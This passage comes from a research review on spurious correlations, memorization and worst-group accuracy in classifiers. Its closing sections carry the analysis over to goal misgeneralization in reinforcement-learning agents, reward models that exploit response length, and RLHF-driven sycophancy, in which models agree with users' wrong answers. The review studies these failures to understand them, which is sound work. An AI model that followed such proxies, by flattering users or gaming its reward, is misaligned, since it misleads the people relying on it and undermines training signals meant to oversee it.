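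The paper then fine-tuned six sizes of pretrained ConvNeXt-V2, an image network, and five sizes of pretrained BERT to convergence. The models had 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among models that fitted every training example and up to 40 points among those that did not.

On Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy kept rising well beyond the size at which models could fit all the training data. On CivilComments, it fell slightly beyond that size. MultiNLI already has balanced classes. No BERT model fit all of the MultiNLI training data, but the larger ones did much better on the worst group.

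Without balancing, or with an unsuitable balancing method, larger models did no better than smaller ones or did worse, most clearly on CivilComments. Pham and colleagues found that increasing model size never hurts under ERM, but they did not test CivilComments. When their ResNet experiments were repeated with balanced classes, larger networks gained more on Waterbirds than in the original experiments. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size but did not change the trend with size. Larger ConvNeXt-V2 networks were more accurate on CelebA, so the architecture or its pretraining also matters.

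Balanced classes alone do not explain why some large models do well, because the reweighted objective from 2020 also balanced the classes and the large models trained with it still did badly. Their poor performance resembles the collapse with heavily weighted examples.

### When larger models do worse

The table summarizes the studies that bear on size or pretraining.

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | Result for the worst group |
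|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, 2020 | Network width or number of random features | Reweighted objective, dataset | Large models that fitted all the data did worse than the best small ones |
| Tu and colleagues | Pretraining, number of counterexamples | Language tasks | Pretraining helped unless counterexamples were scarce |
| Pham and colleagues | Width, depth, starting weights | ERM, training settings within each series | Size did no harm, and helped pretrained models on Waterbirds and MultiNLI |
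| Menon and colleagues | Model complexity, correction after training | Ordinary ERM before the correction | Larger models could do better after the correction |
| Paranjape and colleagues | Pretrained model, training settings | ERM on MultiNLI | Better pretraining helped, but the effect of size is unclear |
| *The Group Robustness is in the Details* | Size, class balancing | Pretraining within each model family | Size helped with suitable balancing and otherwise made no difference or hurt |
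| *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* | Llama model, training method, share of spurious examples | Task within each comparison | The effect of size depended on the method |
| Sarridis and colleagues | Size in matched sets | Pretraining data, image resolution, zero-shot test | Little change on CelebA, erratic on UrbanCars |

Increasing model size does the clearest harm when the loss gives a small minority extra weight, the model trains until it fits every example, the spurious feature is easy to use, and the model's core features are too poor to fit the data without much memorization. Under plain ERM with good pretraining, size usually does no harm. The main exception is CivilComments, where larger pretrained BERT models did worse without suitable class balancing.

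## When memorizing rare examples helps and when it hurts

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proves that memorizing training examples can be necessary for good accuracy. If the data contain many rare kinds of example, a classifier that does not fit the ones it has seen only once does worse on new data. But some networks fit every minority example in training and still misclassify new ones.

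Feldman uses the word more broadly than the papers on spurious attributes do. He gives each training example *i* a memorization score:

$$\mathrm{mem}_i = p_i^{\text{with}} - p_i^{\text{without}}$$

The two terms are the probabilities that the trained classifier labels example *i* correctly with and without that example in its training data. A score near 1 means the classifier gets the label right only if it was trained on the example. Fitting the example may or may not help it classify others.

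The average score over a dataset, or over a group within it, is essentially training accuracy minus accuracy on new data. The ERM network that classified 100% of its worst Waterbirds group correctly in training and 60% in testing therefore had an average score of about 0.40 on that group. A high score means that training on the rest of the data did not lead to the right label, but we cannot tell from the score whether a better rule was available.

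### The cost of ignoring examples seen once

Feldman models the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. The classifier cannot reliably predict a subpopulation's label until it has been trained on an example from it, and nobody knows in advance how common each subpopulation is.

One of his examples has 1,000 training points and two equally likely labels. Half of the data come from 500 uncommon subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000. The other half come from 500,000 outlier subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in a million. About 684 of the training points will be the only ones from their subpopulations.

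| Source of the single example | Number in training | Reduction in test error from fitting all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommon subpopulations | 184 | 9.2 points |
| Outlier subpopulations | 500 | 0.025 points |

Fitting the outliers is almost useless because new examples of the same kind hardly ever appear. But one observation is not enough to tell an outlier from a member of an uncommon subpopulation, so the classifier has to fit all 684 examples to benefit from the 184 that belong to uncommon subpopulations. Doing so lowers its test error from 43.4% to 34.2%, the lowest any algorithm can achieve here.

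Feldman's Theorem 2.3 turns this into a general bound. For examples that appear once, it implies

$$\mathrm{err}(\mathcal{A}) \;\ge\; \mathrm{opt} + \tau_1\, \mathbb{E}[\text{number of single examples misclassified}], \qquad \tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the training algorithm, opt is the lowest achievable error and *α* is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The ratio $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once in *n* examples. In the example it is about 0.00027. A classifier that guesses on the 684 single examples gets about 342 of them wrong, and 342 × 0.00027 is again 9.2%.

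For a more realistic case, Feldman uses a Zipf distribution, in which the *i*-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. If there are ten classes, guessing the labels of these examples adds about 7 percentage points to an optimal error of 15%.

Memorization helps when a substantial share of the data comes from subpopulations with a frequency of around 1/*n*, which are common enough to reappear but rare enough that the training set may contain only one member. Rarity alone is not enough. Suppose we replace the 500 uncommon subpopulations with five common ones, each making up 10% of the data. Half of the training examples are still the only one of their kind, but these are now all outliers, and ignoring them loses only 0.025 points.

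Mislabeled examples can also be worth fitting, as long as the observed label is still the most likely one. If 20% of labels were replaced at random, failing to fit a single example would still increase expected error by at least 80% as much as it would without noise. The argument does not extend to a mislabeled example when the dataset contains many similar examples with correct labels. The right label can then be learned from those examples, and Feldman notes that memorizing the wrong one can do harm.

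Limiting memorization also raises error more for small groups. In one calculation with ten classes and 5,000 subpopulations per group, capping every memorization score at 0.5 adds 1.5 points to the error of a group with 50,000 examples and 3.5 points to that of one with 10,000. A weight penalty is one way to limit memorization, so this effect could partly explain why a strong penalty hurt ERM so badly on the Waterbirds minority.

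### Removing memorized images from the training set

The theory depends on unknown subpopulation frequencies, so nobody can check the bound directly on real images. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) instead tests whether networks memorize examples that help on particular test images. Like the memorization score, the influence of a training example on a test example is the change in the probability of a correct prediction when the training example is left out.

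Computing these values by removing one example at a time would take millions of training runs on a dataset of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Each network trained on a random 70% of the data, so any given image was in the training set of about 70% of the networks. Comparing those networks with the rest gives an estimate for every image at once.

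About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorized images were a mixture of unusual pictures, ambiguous ones and labeling errors, yet they improved accuracy more than random images did. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of memorizing them, because a network that had learned a general rule from an unusual picture would also be less accurate without it.

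To measure effects on individual test images, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class. The training image had to have a memorization score of at least 0.25, and including it in training had to raise the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. In most pairs the two images looked alike, and most of the affected test images depended on only one training image.

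They then retrained networks on CIFAR-100 without the training images from these pairs. Over 100 runs, average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images, it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for 2.38 points of the 2.54-point overall drop. These examples therefore helped almost entirely on a few similar images, as the theory predicts.

Part of this benefit is an artifact of data collection. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 has many of these. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and the two images in those pairs mostly came from different sets of photographs. Feldman and Zhang did not label spurious attributes, so a picture could also count as unusual because of its background.

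In another experiment, they trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except the last layer, and trained new last layers on random subsets. Only 38 training images had a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. The frozen layers had already learned to represent the memorized images like others of their class, so a new last layer could classify them without being trained on their labels. This supports the earlier explanation of why retraining a last layer on the original training data can work less well than retraining it on validation data.

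### How memorization can keep a classifier from learning the core feature

In Feldman's model, the rest of the data do not reveal the label of an example that is the only one of its kind. In the data model of Bayat and colleagues, the core feature predicts the label in every group, so a classifier can learn from other examples how to label a rare one. Memorizing the rare examples can then prevent the classifier from learning that feature.

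In the simulation described earlier, the classifier ends up relying on a large spurious feature only when example-specific noise lets it memorize the minority. With or without noise, it first fits the 90% majority using the spurious feature. Without noise, the minority examples remain misclassified, so they continue to influence the weights strongly, and the classifier eventually shifts to the core feature. With noise, it instead raises the minority's margins through the noise weights.

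The size of this effect follows from the logistic loss. At a margin of -4, a minority example has an influence of 0.98. If the noise weights raise its margin to 4, its influence falls to 0.018, so its push toward the core feature is about 55 times weaker. This argument concerns the course of training, whereas the argument about how much memorization increases the weight norm concerns which solution has the smallest weights.

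Theorem 2.2 of the paper covers a linear model trained by ERM with a weight penalty *λ*. The number of examples *n* goes to infinity, *λ* goes to zero slowly enough that $\lambda\sqrt{n}$ goes to infinity, and the spurious attribute agrees with the label for more than 50.1% of the training examples. Let *d* be the number of noise features, $\sigma_\epsilon$ their standard deviation, *γ* the scale of the spurious feature and *m* the number of majority examples. The theorem states that the classifier fits all the training data and that:

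- If $\sigma_\epsilon$ goes to zero, the classifier relies only on the core feature, and its accuracy on new examples approaches 100%.
- If $\sigma_\epsilon$ stays away from zero, $d \gg \log n$ and $\gamma \gg \sigma_\epsilon\sqrt{d/m}$, the classifier predicts the spurious attribute on new examples with a probability approaching 1.

These conditions appear too weak. Perfect accuracy without example-specific noise also requires an almost noiseless core feature, as in the simulation. More importantly, *d* could grow like $(\log n)^2$ and still satisfy the condition, but the minority would then eventually far outnumber the noise features. The classifier could not memorize so many examples, the noise weights would average out, and the classifier would rely on the core feature. Puli and colleagues' related theorem avoids this problem by requiring the number of dimensions to grow with the size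 of the minority. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than the theorem as stated.

### Training that compensates for held-out errors

Bayat and colleagues use the same idea in memorization-aware training. They first train two auxiliary networks, each on a random half of the training data, in a way that encourages reliance on spurious features. Each network then predicts the labels of the other half. A network could memorize a minority example in its own half but is likely to misclassify one in the other half, so these predictions identify minority examples without group labels.

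The method then trains a new network *f* with the loss

$$\ell\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x) + \log \bar{p}^{\,\mathrm{ho}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),\; y\Big)$$

where $\bar{p}^{\,\mathrm{ho}}$ is the held-out probability of each class, adjusted to match how often the auxiliary predictions are correct. Suppose the classes are balanced, the attribute agrees with the label for 95% of examples, and the auxiliary networks always predict the attribute. The correct class then has a held-out probability of 0.95 for majority examples and 0.05 for minority ones. When the new network's outputs are still zero, each majority example has an influence of 0.05 and each minority example 0.95. There are 19 majority examples for every minority one, so the groups balance exactly and the spurious feature gets no initial push.

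The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent. When group labels were available for choosing the model, group DRO also used them in training. Otherwise, it used groups inferred from the same kind of auxiliary networks.

| Dataset | Group labels for choosing the model | ERM | Memorization-aware training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Yes | 72.6 | 88.1 | 86.5 |
| CelebA | Yes | 47.2 | 90.5 | 88.3 |
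| MultiNLI | Yes | 67.9 | 74.6 | 73.4 |
| CivilComments | Yes | 69.5 | 74.0 | 73.8 |
| Waterbirds | No | 66.4 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | No | 54.3 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| MultiNLI | No | 67.9 | 73.0 | 72.1 |
| CivilComments | No | 67.2 | 68.1 | 72.2 |

The gains over ERM on the image datasets are large, but much of the improvement could come from the auxiliary networks rather than the new loss. When group labels were unavailable, group DRO with inferred groups did about as well as the new loss on three datasets and better on CivilComments. Two other methods that need no group labels in training also reached over 90% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, the held-out probabilities reflect the rarity of blond hair, so the loss also corrects for that imbalance.

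In an appendix, Bayat and colleagues show that adding a shift to the model's output can change the limit of gradient descent, whereas reweighting the examples cannot. But that shift grows with the norm of the model's weights, while the shift in their method stays fixed. On separable data, a fixed shift acts like reweighting late in training, so its effect fades. The method probably works because training stops before then. Bayat and colleagues stopped training early based on worst-group validation accuracy.

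They also estimated memorization scores on Waterbirds. Under ERM, the minority groups had higher scores than the majority groups, while their method made the scores lower and more even. This fits their account but isn't independent evidence for it, because a group's average score is its training accuracy minus its accuracy on new examples. Any method that improves accuracy on new examples without improving training accuracy will therefore lower the score.

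### Telling useful memorization from harmful memorization

Feldman's theory connects the two cases through a condition he calls coupling, which requires that fitting an example affect predictions on the rest of its subpopulation. When coupling is weaker, the guaranteed increase in error from not fitting the example shrinks in proportion.

In the linear model with noise features, coupling requires a training example to share details with new examples. Suppose a training point's noise vector has a squared length of 10. Adding 0.2 times that vector to the weights raises the point's margin by 2 and barely affects any other point. Now suppose that 80% of the squared length comes from details shared by all members of a rare subpopulation. The same change then also raises a new member's margin by 1.6, which is enough to correct a misclassification by moving the margin from -1 to 0.6.

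Memorizing rare examples can help or hurt a classifier that maximizes the margin. Feldman proves that linear classifiers with close to the maximum margin have strong coupling (fitting one member of a subpopulation improves predictions on the others) when members of a subpopulation resemble each other and differ enough from everything else. In the model of Sagawa and colleagues, the noise in one minority point is unrelated to the noise in another, so fitting it doesn't help classify new examples.

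Memorizing rare examples also hurts only if the network could have learned a more general rule that covers them. The 56 waterbirds on land share visible features with the 1,057 on water, so a network could learn to recognize them from the larger group. An unusual bird may share no such features with other examples, in which case memorizing it doesn't replace a more general rule.

The memorization score is high in all of these cases, so it cannot distinguish them. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, makes the related point that models are likely to memorize every example in the tail of a distribution, but some of these examples do not affect any test example. Two further measurements are needed to tell the cases apart.

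| Case | Accuracy on new similar examples after removing the memorized ones | Accuracy on them after training that favors the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| Rare subpopulation with its own details | Falls | Stays the same or falls |
| Outlier or labeling error | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| Minority fitted through noise | Hardly changes | Rises |

The removal test should remove similar examples together. If the network can learn the same thing from several examples, removing only one may have no visible effect even though the set is useful. Feldman and Zhang could detect the effects of single images because most of the affected test images depended on only one training image.

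Memorizing minority examples can be better than ignoring them but worse than learning the core feature, so whether it helps depends on the training objective. On Waterbirds, a strong weight penalty, which limits memorization, lowered worst-group accuracy under ERM but raised it under group DRO. With less memorization, the network apparently ignored the minority under ERM but learned more about the birds under group DRO.

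Whether memorization hurts also depends on the strength of the example-specific features. Bayat and colleagues varied only the size of these features in a regression task with noisy targets. When the features were weak, the model learned the true function and used them only to fit the remaining noise. When they were ten times stronger, the model relied on them so much that it learned the function only partly. Bayat and colleagues call the first case good memorization and compare it with Feldman's theory. But memorization is merely harmless in their example, whereas the classifier needs it in Feldman's theory.

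### Memorization in language models

Research on text has tested the benefits of memorizing rare examples more than the harms. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first empirical test of the long-tail theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extended the theory, arguing that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. If this is right, looking only at test examples that resemble a memorized one would underestimate the value of memorization.

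Exact memorization, a common measure for language models, tests whether a model can reproduce a training passage word for word. This matters for privacy, but it does not show whether memorizing the passage helps the model answer other questions or takes the place of learning a more general rule. Comparing models trained with and without the passage would come closer to showing this, though it takes a lot of compute for large models. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, also cautions that it is unclear how well the theoretical settings represent typical datasets. Bayat and colleagues leave to future work when memorization helps or hurts large language models.

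## What this implies about proxy goals in large AI systems

Developers train many AI systems on feedback about which behavior people want. If a proxy, such as agreeing with the user, matches the intended goal in 95% of the training cases, a system with enough capacity could follow the proxy and memorize the other 5%. It would then score 100% in training, about 95% on new cases with the same mix, and close to zero on new cases where the proxy and the goal disagree. A system that had learned the intended goal would also score 100% in training, so the training score can't distinguish the two. Distinguishing them requires measuring accuracy separately on new cases where the proxy and the goal disagree, as with minority groups.

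The analogy with classifiers applies only if the system fits nearly all of its feedback, the proxy and the goal rarely conflict in that feedback, the proxy is easier to use than the goal, and the system can memorize the exceptions without learning the goal. How well these conditions hold depends on the kind of training.

### An agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. This differs from cases where the agent gets stuck or acts at random because its abilities have failed to carry over.

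One of their experiments used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. They trained the agent with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely, on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right end. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins and a baseline agent in 55.50%, so most of its successes were probably accidental.

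Goal misgeneralization doesn't require memorization. Moving right worked in every training level, so the agent had no exceptions to memorize. The rewards fit both goals equally well, and moving right was apparently easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues then added counterexamples by placing the coin randomly in some training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing it in more levels helped further. If an agent that only moves right still gets about half of the randomly placed coins, the proxy failed in only about 1% of training levels in the 2% case. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find a coin anywhere.

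Image classifiers with a similar share of counterexamples often kept relying on the spurious attribute. I suspect CoinRun differs because the coin looks the same everywhere, which makes it a nearly noiseless core feature. Also, 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000, and learning to recognize a coin is probably easier than memorizing 2,000 routes.

A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues had a less encouraging result. They trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner, then enlarged the region where the cheese could be. The agent kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. This still doesn't require memorization, because an agent can go to the corner first and look for the cheese from there.

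Even a small agent can have more than one proxy. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The reward estimates were highest at the wall where the coin had been in training, but when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

### Pretraining

Language models usually train on most of their pretraining text only once or a few times. In a single pass, the model predicts each passage before training on it, so it cannot have memorized that passage. Its average training loss is then a fair estimate of its loss on new text, unless the training text contains many duplicates. The model also cannot reach zero loss, because the next word is often unpredictable.

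The argument from memorized exceptions is therefore weak for pretraining. Statistical skew is a more plausible concern, since it requires only frequent majority examples and limited training time. An affected model would do badly on rare exceptions even during training, though these errors might barely change the average loss. This conclusion is inferred from the theory of small models rather than measured on pretrained language models.

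### Preference data and reward models

After pretraining, developers often train a reward model, which scores responses, on pairs in which people preferred one response to the other. The standard formula for the probability that response $y^+$ beats $y^-$ for a prompt *x* is

$$p(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where *r* is the reward and $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. Training minimizes $-\log p$, which is the logistic loss again, with the difference between the two rewards as the margin.

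If the reward is a linear function of fixed features, the reward model is a linear classifier on the differences between the two responses' features. The max-margin theorem then applies directly whenever the pairs are separable. If people usually preferred the longer response, the pairs in which they preferred the shorter one are the minority group. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length and the number of paragraphs among the properties that reward models exploit.

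In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) come closest to measuring the whole pattern. They used two sets of human preferences, PRISM with about 58,000 pairs and Community with about 137,000. For each set, they trained a one-billion-parameter model on each of 25 overlapping subsets, so that each pair was in the training data 20 times and held out 5 times. The average probability of the correct preference when a pair was in the training data, minus the average when it was held out, is essentially Feldman's memorization score.

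The reward models tended to get a pair right without training on it when the preferred response was the longer or more complex one, but tended to need the pair in training when it was the simpler one. In PRISM, the most memorized pairs had very short preferred responses, some only one word long. The models also generalized to responses that complied with a request but had to memorize cases in which people preferred a refusal.

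These results match the analogy well. However, memorization was also high for pairs in which the user strongly preferred one response, which does not fit the analogy because one would expect those pairs to be easy. The training objective for PRISM used the strength of the preference, which may explain part of this, but the same pattern appeared for Community, where the objective did not use it.

Verhoeven and colleagues caution that their results are associations, so they do not show that memorizing the exceptions kept the models from learning a better rule. Five held-out runs per pair also give noisy estimates, and the features they examined explained only 39% of the variation in memorization on PRISM and 33% on Community.

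Length is also only partly spurious, because an extra paragraph can make an answer better, unlike the background of a photo, which never makes a bird a waterbird. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that some of the correlation between length and reward reflects real information in longer responses.

Developers can limit memorization by training for only one pass. According to *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a Cohere language model, reward models memorized so much that their performance collapsed on a second pass over the data. Cohere therefore trained them for one pass over about 4 million lower-quality examples and then one pass over about 350,000 better ones. The collapse shows that memorization can be harmful at this scale, but it doesn't show that a spurious attribute was involved.

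Some preference data contain no exceptions, as in CoinRun. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) used the task of picking the odd one out from five foods, four from one category and one from another. A reward model trained on lists with four fruits, for example, could succeed with the rule "not a fruit". On other categories, such models often did no better than chance (20%), probably because they had learned this kind of rule.

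A similar problem can arise when one language model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studied direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. With a single pair of writers, training accuracy and margins rose without a matching improvement in the model's performance. Any trait that distinguishes the two writers can also distinguish preferred from rejected responses, so more varied writers should help, as the paper's theory also predicts.

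### Reinforcement learning on a learned reward

In reinforcement learning, a system trains on its own recent behavior, which changes as it learns. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on each batch of recent play three times before collecting a new one. A system has less opportunity to memorize such data than a fixed dataset, although it can still memorize tasks that recur many times. Memorizing individual solutions also tends to make a system incompetent in new situations, which would not count as goal misgeneralization.

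A learned reward creates a different risk. If the reward model gives high scores to agreement, a language model earns a high reward even for agreeing with a false claim, so the rewards contain no exception for it to fit. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralization, where the reward is right but the agent learns a different goal.

The two problems can still be connected. The reward model may have memorized training pairs in which agreement was wrong, but what it memorized does not apply to the new responses a language model writes, so it scores those by its general rule. I infer this from the findings of Verhoeven and colleagues, who did not train a language model against their reward models.

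Sycophancy is the tendency to go along with the user's view even when it is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimizing the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases sycophancy when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among the model's high-reward responses. For instance, if 30% of a model's responses are sycophantic but 60% of its highest-scoring ones are, training it to respond like the highest-scoring ones doubles the rate. In the paper's experiments, the difference between these two shares predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall.

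### Counterexamples labeled by a weaker model

Counterexamples helped in CoinRun because the reward for them was correct. People may not be able to judge the work of more capable systems as reliably. Researchers study this problem by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. If the strong model outperforms the weaker one, they call the result weak-to-strong generalization.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, varied the minority's share separately in the teacher's labeled data ($\eta_\ell$) and in the data that the teacher then labels for the student ($\eta_u$). In their regression theory, the student represents the groups more simply than the teacher. If the two representations have nothing in common and the student has plenty of data, their errors are proportional to

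$$E_{\text{teacher}} \propto p_T + (\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2 s, \qquad E_{\text{student}} \propto 1 + (\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2 s$$

with the same constant for both. Here $\eta_t$ is the minority's share of the test data, $p_T$ measures the complexity of the teacher's representation of the groups, and *s* measures how clearly that representation separates them.

When $p_T = 5$ and *s* = 10, a teacher trained on 5% minority examples has an error of 14 on a test of minority examples alone. On the same test, a student trained on the teacher's labels has an error of 1 if its own data are also 5% minority, but 3 if they are balanced. The student learns the teacher's average error on the data the teacher labels, and that average is smallest when those data have the same mix of groups as the teacher's training data.

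Liu and colleagues combined five pretrained image networks into ten teacher-student pairs, froze the networks, and trained only their final classifiers. The table shows how the gain in worst-group accuracy, meaning the student's accuracy minus the teacher's, changed as the minority's share of the student's data increased. In BFFHQ the task is to tell young faces from old ones, with gender as the spurious attribute, and in BG-COCO it is to tell cats from dogs, with indoor or outdoor scenes as the spurious attribute.

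| Dataset | Minority share for the biased teacher | Balanced teacher: pairs with a larger gain | Biased teacher: pairs with a smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Since the teacher stays the same within each comparison, a smaller gain means the student became less accurate. More counterexamples therefore usually helped when the teacher was unbiased and hurt when it was biased. A likely reason, beyond the regression theory, is that a biased teacher mislabels many minority examples, so adding them adds wrong labels.

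Liu and colleagues retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that is robust to wrong labels. This raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21% on Waterbirds, 4% on BFFHQ and 8% on BG-COCO, compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training.

The study does not test memorized exceptions. The theory assumes more examples than effective dimensions for both models, so neither can fit arbitrary labels. The results concern classifiers on fixed image features, and extending them to human supervision of an advanced system is speculative.

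### What changes with model size

A larger model may have better core features and so need to memorize fewer exceptions, as in many of the studies of pretrained classifiers. It also has more room to memorize them. But Puli and colleagues' theorem suggests that a model needs only enough capacity to memorize the exceptions, which a model with a billion parameters trained on a hundred thousand preference pairs probably already has. If so, making it larger should affect its features more than its ability to memorize.

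However, better features do not necessarily make the intended goal easier to learn. A larger model may also be better at inferring what the user believes, which would make agreeing with the user an easier proxy to follow.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured agreement in five reward models. They chose questions that each model could answer correctly on its own, then added a suggestion from the user. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model preferred the user's suggested answer.

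| Reward model | Parameters | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen | 0.6 billion | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen | 8 billion | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| Skywork-Llama | 8 billion | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| AllenAI-Llama | 8 billion | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| DeBERTa, an older model | Not compared by size | 63.3 | 60.2 |

The two Skywork-Qwen models had the same reward training, and the larger one agreed with wrong answers much less often. However, the two Llama models are the same size and have closely related base models, yet they differ by even more, so reward training can evidently matter at least as much as size. The size comparison is also imperfect because each model had its own set of questions.

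Attempts to remove a shortcut can overcorrect. Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models scored correct math solutions above wrong ones, and whether lengthening the correct solution changed this. The older DeBERTa model favored long solutions. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to prevent that preference, penalized length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

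Other comparisons by model size give conflicting results. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) used small vision-language models to score how well descriptions matched pictures of fantasy characters. Larger models were less sycophantic (correlation -0.96), but the reported significance levels imply that only about six models were tested. The correlation between size and a related measure, of scores that did not match the evidence, was weaker (-0.74) and not statistically significant. By contrast, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an evaluation of twelve leading models in which several components of sycophancy increased with model capacity.

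None of these comparisons measured how well the models fitted the exceptions in their training data, so they cannot show whether extra capacity to memorize contributed. Verhoeven and colleagues came closer by repeating a smaller version of their study with a larger model from the same family. The two models' memorization scores were strongly correlated, and the conclusions were the same. But the correlation shows only that both models tended to memorize the same pairs. Finding out whether size makes the problem worse would require training reward models of several sizes on the same preferences and comparing their accuracy on new exceptions.
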